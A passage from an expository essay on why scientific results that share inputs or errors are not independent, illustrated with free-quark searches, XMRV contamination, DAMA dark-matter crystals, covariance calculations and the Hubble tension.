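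A Stanford experiment shows why this matters. Quarks carry one-third or two-thirds of the electron's charge, and physicists believe they exist only inside larger particles. In 1981 the Stanford team reported what looked like free quarks. The team levitated small niobium balls and measured how far they swung in an oscillating electric field, which depends on their charge. Of 39 measurements, 14 gave the fractional charge of a quark.

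The team could see each charge while it was deciding which runs to accept and which corrections to apply. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a random number to each charge until the team had made those decisions. According to Junk and Lyons, the team then published no further results. The lack of further results doesn't prove that expectation had produced the fractional charges, but almost every other search for free quarks found nothing.

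Many teams can make the same kind of mistake. In 2003 four experiments reported evidence for a particle called the Θ⁺, made of four quarks and an antiquark, and six more did so over the next couple of years. Larger studies found no sign of it, including one that repeated an earlier experiment with the same reaction and beam energy but far more data. Junk and Lyons conclude that the particle does not exist. The possible reasons they give for the false results include selection rules that teams chose without blinding, poor estimates of the background, and bad luck. The later teams also knew from the first reports what mass to look for.

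Blind analysis does not correct a wrong input. A secret offset would not have corrected the viscosity value that misled Millikan or revealed OPERA's loose cable. Blinding can even make such a mistake awkward to fix, because a team that corrects a real fault after seeing its answer can no longer call the analysis fully blind.

### Coded samples and a mouse virus

Laboratories can code their samples so that the people running the tests don't know which blood came from patients. Somebody else labels the tubes and keeps the key. Coded samples helped settle a dispute about chronic fatigue syndrome, an illness of unknown cause that brings disabling exhaustion for at least six months.

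In October 2009 an American team reported that many patients with chronic fatigue syndrome carried XMRV, a virus related to one found in mice. Erlwein, Kaye and colleagues (2010), in *Failure to Detect the Novel Retrovirus XMRV in Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, give the count as 68 of 101 patients. The rate among healthy people was 3.7 percent, according to *Absence of evidence of Xenotropic Murine Leukemia Virus-related virus infection*. The team used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect.

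In 2010 a second group, led by Shyh-Ching Lo, reported mouse-virus sequences in 32 of 37 patients and 3 of 44 blood donors. *Serologic and PCR testing of persons with chronic fatigue syndrome* (Satterfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2011) points out that these came from viruses related to XMRV and not from XMRV itself, although the result had looked like a confirmation.

Mouse DNA in the test tubes could produce both results. B. Huber of Tufts University explained at a 2010 workshop that each mouse cell contains about 50 copies of DNA from viruses of this family, so less than one cell's worth could turn a test positive. *The xenotropic murine leukemia virus-related retrovirus debate continues at first international workshop* reports that Huber's group tested 184 patients and 25 healthy people. One of the group's PCR tests gave some positives, including sequences identical to the published ones.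 Every positive sample also contained other mouse DNA, some of it mitochondrial. A virus infection would not put mouse mitochondrial DNA into human blood, so the group attributed the positives to contamination.

Contamination also explains why the two original reports found different sequences. If one virus were spreading among patients, both groups should have found much the same sequences, but traces of DNA from different mice could easily give different ones.

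If contamination had reached tubes at random, it would have affected samples from patients and healthy people equally. *Xenotropic murine leukemia virus-related virus is not associated with chronic fatigue syndrome* reported that pattern, with faint signals in 15 percent of patients and at least as large a share of the comparison group. To produce the 2009 paper's result of 67 percent of patients against 4 percent of healthy people, contamination must have reached the patients' samples more often. One laboratory behind that paper later found that some of its patients' samples contained a laboratory copy of XMRV's DNA, and withdrew its data.

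Other teams kept failing to find the virus. In one blinded study in 2010, three laboratories received blood from 51 patients and 56 healthy people. Satterfield and colleagues tested 45 patients and 42 other people from more than 20 American states. *No Evidence for XMRV Nucleic Acids, Infectious Virus or Anti-XMRV Antibodies* describes a study that used several techniques to test 58 Canadian patients and 57 controls. Someone who believed in the virus could still argue that these teams had chosen the wrong patients or used weaker tests. Satterfield and colleagues took the objection about patients seriously, because six earlier negative studies had defined the illness more broadly than the original study had.

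Two blinded studies answered both replies. In 2011 Graham Simmons and colleagues collected blood from 15 people who had already tested positive for the viruses, 14 of them patients, and from 15 healthy donors who had tested negative. They sent coded samples, including duplicates, to nine laboratories. Seven found no sign of the viruses. The other two reported positives about as often in healthy donors as in patients and got inconsistent results from duplicate samples.

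In 2012 the teams behind both original reports took part in a larger study with a third laboratory, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They tested coded blood from 147 patients and 146 healthy people, and PCR found neither virus in anyone. An antibody test was positive in nine people from each group. The journals had already retracted both original papers.

The duplicates made the 2011 study especially informative. When a laboratory gets different results from two tubes of the same blood, the choice of patients can't explain the difference.

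Coding can't remove an error introduced before the samples were coded. If the patients' blood had passed through a room full of mouse cells and the healthy donors' blood had not, all nine laboratories might have found more virus in patients, and their agreement would have been worthless. The organisers therefore have to collect and store both groups' blood in the same way. Coding also can't reveal that a test is too weak to detect the virus, so laboratories need to test samples known to contain it.

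### A dark-matter signal and the same crystals

Researchers tested the same blood in different laboratories to find out whether XMRV tests were misleading. Physicists took a similar approach to testing a long-standing claim about dark matter.

If dark matter consists of particles, the Sun's motion through the galaxy should drive a steady stream of them through the Earth. In early June the Earth's motion around the Sun adds to this speed, and in December it subtracts from it. The number of particles hitting a detector should therefore rise and fall once a year:

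change in rate = S × cos(2π(t − t₀)/1 year)

Here t₀ is about 2 June, and S is the size of the seasonal change.

The DAMA collaboration looks for this pattern with sodium iodide crystals that flash when a particle hits them. It first reported an annual signal in 1997, and its later detector, DAMA/LIBRA, has found one 12.9 times its standard error. Chance is no longer a serious explanation, but a seasonal fault in the equipment, or in how the team handles the background, would also return every year, so more data from the same detector would add little.

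The signal did not appear in detectors made of other materials. *Hunting dark matter* (2026) mentions two, XENON100 and LUX, which used liquid xenon. But dark matter might affect sodium or iodine much more than xenon, so comparing the results required assumptions about particles that nobody has identified.

Two experiments avoided this problem by keeping sodium iodide and changing nearly everything else. ANAIS-112 ran in a laboratory at Canfranc in Spain, and COSINE-100 at Yangyang in South Korea. Whatever dark matter does to sodium iodide in Italy, it should also do in Spain and Korea. Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112*, combined the results. The table gives S in flashes per day, per kilogram of crystal and per kiloelectronvolt (keV), a unit of energy:

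| Experiment | Flashes of 1–6 keV | Flashes of 2–6 keV |
|---|---|---|
| DAMA/LIBRA | 0.0105 ± 0.0011 | 0.0102 ± 0.0008 |
| COSINE-100, first three years | 0.0052 ± 0.0042 | 0.0067 ± 0.0047 |
| ANAIS-112, first three years | −0.0040 ± 0.0037 | −0.0002 ± 0.0037 |
| Both, about six years each | 0.0005 ± 0.0019 | 0.0027 ± 0.0021 |

COSINE's first three years of data could not settle the question, because the measured value of 0.0052 is about as far from zero as from DAMA's value. The six-year combination is compatible with no signal and disagrees with DAMA's result by 4.7 standard errors in the wider energy range and 3.5 in the narrower one. A July 2026 review, *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors*, gives these results as current. ANAIS continued taking data until January 2026, so its last years of data may make these figures more precise.

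A failure to find a signal means little if the analysis would have missed it. Carlin and colleagues therefore simulated about 10,000 experiments containing a signal of DAMA's size. On average, their method underestimated the signal by about 0.0004, or 4 percent, which is far too little to hide it. The *Snowmass2021 Cosmic Frontier White Paper* (2022) reports that ANAIS used a blind analysis, so its physicists could not adjust their selection rules to make the signal appear or vanish.

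Keeping sodium iodide as the material made a negative result much harder to explain away, but it would have made a positive one less convincing. If all three experiments had found the signal, the cause might have been some seasonal behaviour of sodium iodide or, since all three laboratories are in the northern hemisphere, some other effect of summer. The stream of dark matter should peak in June everywhere, whereas the seasons are reversed in the south, so a detector in Australia could have distinguished a dark matter signal from a seasonal effect.

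The remaining doubt is about the crystals. A nucleus struck by dark matter produces less light than an electron with the same energy, and physicists call the ratio the quenching factor. Suppose it were 30 percent in DAMA's crystals and 15 percent in the others. A nucleus recoiling with 10 keV would register as a 3 keV flash in DAMA's crystals and a 1.5 keV flash in the others, so flashes of the same size would come from nuclei with different recoil energies. DAMA does report higher factors than recent measurements by other groups. ANAIS and COSINE bought their crystals from the same company, which grew them from similar powder, so the two could share a peculiarity that DAMA's crystals lack.

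Both teams measured the factors for their own crystals and addressed the discrepancy in their six-year papers, which weakens this explanation. The cause of DAMA's signal is still unknown. Carlin and colleagues note that attempts to reconcile it with other experiments, through unusual dark matter or detector effects, have not worked.

### Calculating the overlap

Researchers often know which input their experiments share. Two experiments may both rely on one measurement of a beam's energy, which everyone knows could be slightly wrong. Junk and Lyons explain that particle physicists list each source of systematic error separately and estimate how far it could shift the result, often by rerunning a simulation with the uncertain input slightly higher or lower. They then compare the two experiments' lists, treating shifts from a source on both lists as shared and all others as independent.

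Suppose each of two experiments has an uncertainty of 3 units of its own and one of 4 units from the beam energy. The squares add up, so each has a total uncertainty of √(9 + 16), or 5. The number that describes the overlap is the covariance:

covariance = (shift in result 1) × (shift in result 2), added up over the shared sources

Here it is 4 × 4 = 16. Physicists put these numbers into a covariance matrix, a table with each result's own variance on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere:

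| | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | 25 | 16 |
| Result 2 | 16 | 25 |

The variance of the average is the sum of all four entries in the covariance matrix divided by four, or 20.5, so its uncertainty is 4.5. Ignoring the overlap would give 3.5. The effective number of independent studies in the pair is only about 1.2.

The shared error has the opposite effect when physicists test whether the two results disagree. An error in the beam energy moves both results together, so it can't explain a gap between them. The uncertainty of the difference is √(9 + 9), or about 4.2, but treating the errors as unrelated would give 7.1. If the results are 10 units apart, they disagree by 2.4 standard errors, not 1.4. A team that ignores the shared error will therefore underestimate both the uncertainty of the average and the significance of the disagreement.

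If raising the beam energy pushed one result up and the other down, the covariance would be −16, and the average would have an uncertainty of only 2.1. Choosing methods with opposite biases reduces error in the same way, because the biases offset each other in the average.

Exaggerating an uncertainty can make the final uncertainty of a combined analysis too small. Junk and Lyons warn that the analysis may treat a measurement as more sensitive to a shared input than it really is, and then use the measurement to constrain that input too tightly.

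The method works only for errors that somebody has listed, and some entries in the matrix are little more than guesses. Physicists sometimes estimate a theory's uncertainty from the spread among several theorists' predictions, but those predictions may all contain the same mistake.

### The Hubble constant

Astronomers face this problem when they measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding. A value of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec means that a galaxy one megaparsec (about 3.26 million light years) further away recedes 70 kilometres per second faster.

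A galaxy's distance is harder to measure than its speed. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes the usual solution, a three-step "ladder". Astronomers first measure a few nearby distances, called anchors, by geometry. They use the anchors to work out the true brightness of certain stars, such as Cepheids, whose brightness rises and falls with a period that depends on their luminosity. Finally, they use those stars to find the distances of galaxies in which a Type Ia supernova has exploded. These supernovae all have nearly the same true brightness and are visible far enough away to measure the expansion.

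An error in an anchor carries through every later step. If astronomers underestimate the anchor distances by 2.3 percent, they will underestimate every other distance by the same proportion, and their Hubble constant will be about 2.3 percent too high no matter how many supernovae they observe.

By 2025 astronomers had published many values of the Hubble constant, using several kinds of star and distant object, and these values shared some steps but not others. *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025) combined the separate distance measurements in one calculation, instead of the finished values, so that each shared step enters as a covariance. For example, every distance that relies on the anchor galaxy NGC 4258 shares the uncertainty in that galaxy's distance. This uncertainty is about 1.5 percent, which would limit any Hubble constant based only on NGC 4258 to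 about ±1.1 km/s/Mpc, even with unlimited data.

The group voted on which methods to include in its main result before calculating any combined value. Of 29 voters, 28 voted to include Cepheids, but only a minority wanted newer methods such as Mira variables, another kind of pulsating star. Voting first stopped people from choosing methods because they gave a preferred combined value. It was weaker protection than a hidden offset, though, because most of the methods already had published values that the voters could have known.

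The main result is 73.50 ± 0.81. Casertano and colleagues then left out one ingredient at a time:

| Left out | Hubble constant |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.50 ± 0.81 |
| Cepheids | 72.51 ± 1.30 |
| Red giants (and a galaxy method that depends on them) | 73.53 ± 0.88 |
| The anchor NGC 4258 | 73.08 ± 0.92 |
| Distances to stars in the Milky Way | 73.61 ± 0.93 |
| Type Ia supernovae | 73.43 ± 1.80 |
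| Data from the Hubble telescope | 73.75 ± 1.33 |
| Data from the Webb telescope | 73.00 ± 0.86 |

Leaving out Cepheids changes the value the most, but most of the drop comes from losing supernovae. Without Cepheids, 20 of the 55 nearby supernovae have no known distance and can't be used in the calculation. When the group removed those supernovae but kept the Cepheids, the value fell to 72.87. The Cepheids themselves therefore account for less than 0.4 of the change.

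The rows agree closely, partly because they share most of their data. Casertano and colleagues note this and warn against treating the rows as separate measurements. If a single input were bad, leaving it out should make the result jump, and there is no large jump. But the rows would agree just as closely if an error affected all the inputs.

For a stronger check, the group built two routes that share no data. The first uses anchors in and around the Milky Way, along with Cepheids, supernovae and a method based on elliptical galaxies, and gives 73.11 ± 0.92. The second starts from NGC 4258 and uses red giants to calibrate a method based on the graininess of galaxies' light. It also includes galaxies whose distances astronomers can measure directly from clouds of water vapour orbiting a black hole, and gives 73.45 ± 1.78. The agreement between these two results is better evidence than the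 whole table, although the second is too imprecise to reveal an error of 1 or 2 units in the first.

### What the agreement leaves unsettled

This care is needed because another method gives a different answer. The cosmic microwave background is radiation left over from the early universe. Applying the standard model of cosmology to its pattern gives a Hubble constant of 67.24 ± 0.35. This differs from the network's value by 7.1 standard errors, a discrepancy astronomers call the Hubble tension.

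Casertano and colleagues write that their results "discredit the expectation of 'unknown unknowns'" that could mislead the local measurements. That claim is too strong if it covers errors common to every route. Elsewhere they make the narrower claim that a bias in "any single method or dataset" can't remove the tension, and the table and the two separate routes support that claim well.

Nearly the whole network does share some assumptions. Galaxies have their own motions in addition to the expansion, and astronomers correct for these using a map of nearby matter. Removing that correction lowers the result only to 73.06. The calculation also depends on an assumption about how the expansion has changed in recent times. *The DESI results impact the local determination of H0* (2026) examines this dependence with the network's own data. Allowing for the changing expansion alters a typical calculated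 distance by about 4 percent. The two Hubble constants differ by 9 percent, so a modest error in a 4 percent correction could not explain the difference.

The size of the gap is the best argument against a hidden error on the local side. Roy Choudhury (2026), in *Updated 1.1% Precision Values of the Hubble Constant with Corrected Pantheon+*, calculates that bringing the network down to 67.24 would require the more distant supernovae all to be about 20 percent fainter than astronomers think, a shift of 0.236 magnitudes (the astronomers' unit of brightness). In 2026, astronomers found an error in the estimated masses of some of the supernovae's home galaxies, but its effect on the network was equivalent to a shift of only 0.0085 magnitudes. Correcting it gave 73.26 ± 0.81.

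Roy Choudhury also replaced the distant supernovae with those in a newer catalogue from the Dark Energy Survey, and got 73.27 ± 0.83. Of the 220 supernovae in the new set, 196 were also in the old catalogue, so the comparison mainly tests whether recalibrating the same supernovae changes the answer, and provides little independent confirmation. Nobody has published the covariance between the two catalogues, so Roy Choudhury had to set it to zero when estimating the uncertainty of the conversion between them. Chen and Wang's summary of seven routes, at 73.30 ± 0.92, also draws on much of the evidence already in the network.

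The low values also rely on shared data and assumptions. The "inverse" distance ladder works inwards from the early universe, using patterns in the distribution of galaxies and then supernovae, and gives about 67. But *On The Stability Of H0 And The Inverse Distance Ladder* (2026) points out that the ladder's scale comes from the microwave background, so it can't independently check the background's value. Another estimate, 68.51 ± 0.58, uses the amounts of light elements formed in the first minutes after the Big Bang instead of the background's pattern. It still relies on the standard model of cosmology, so if that model is wrong, both low values could be wrong.

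The network therefore makes a simple mistake in one local method an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't identify the right one. Theorists have proposed many changes to the standard model, and Aarhus Cosmology's *The H0 Advent Calendar* (2026) began testing 24 of them in December. It tests them all against the same data, including a local calibration of the supernovae, so a bias in that calibration would favour whichever model happened to reproduce its effect.
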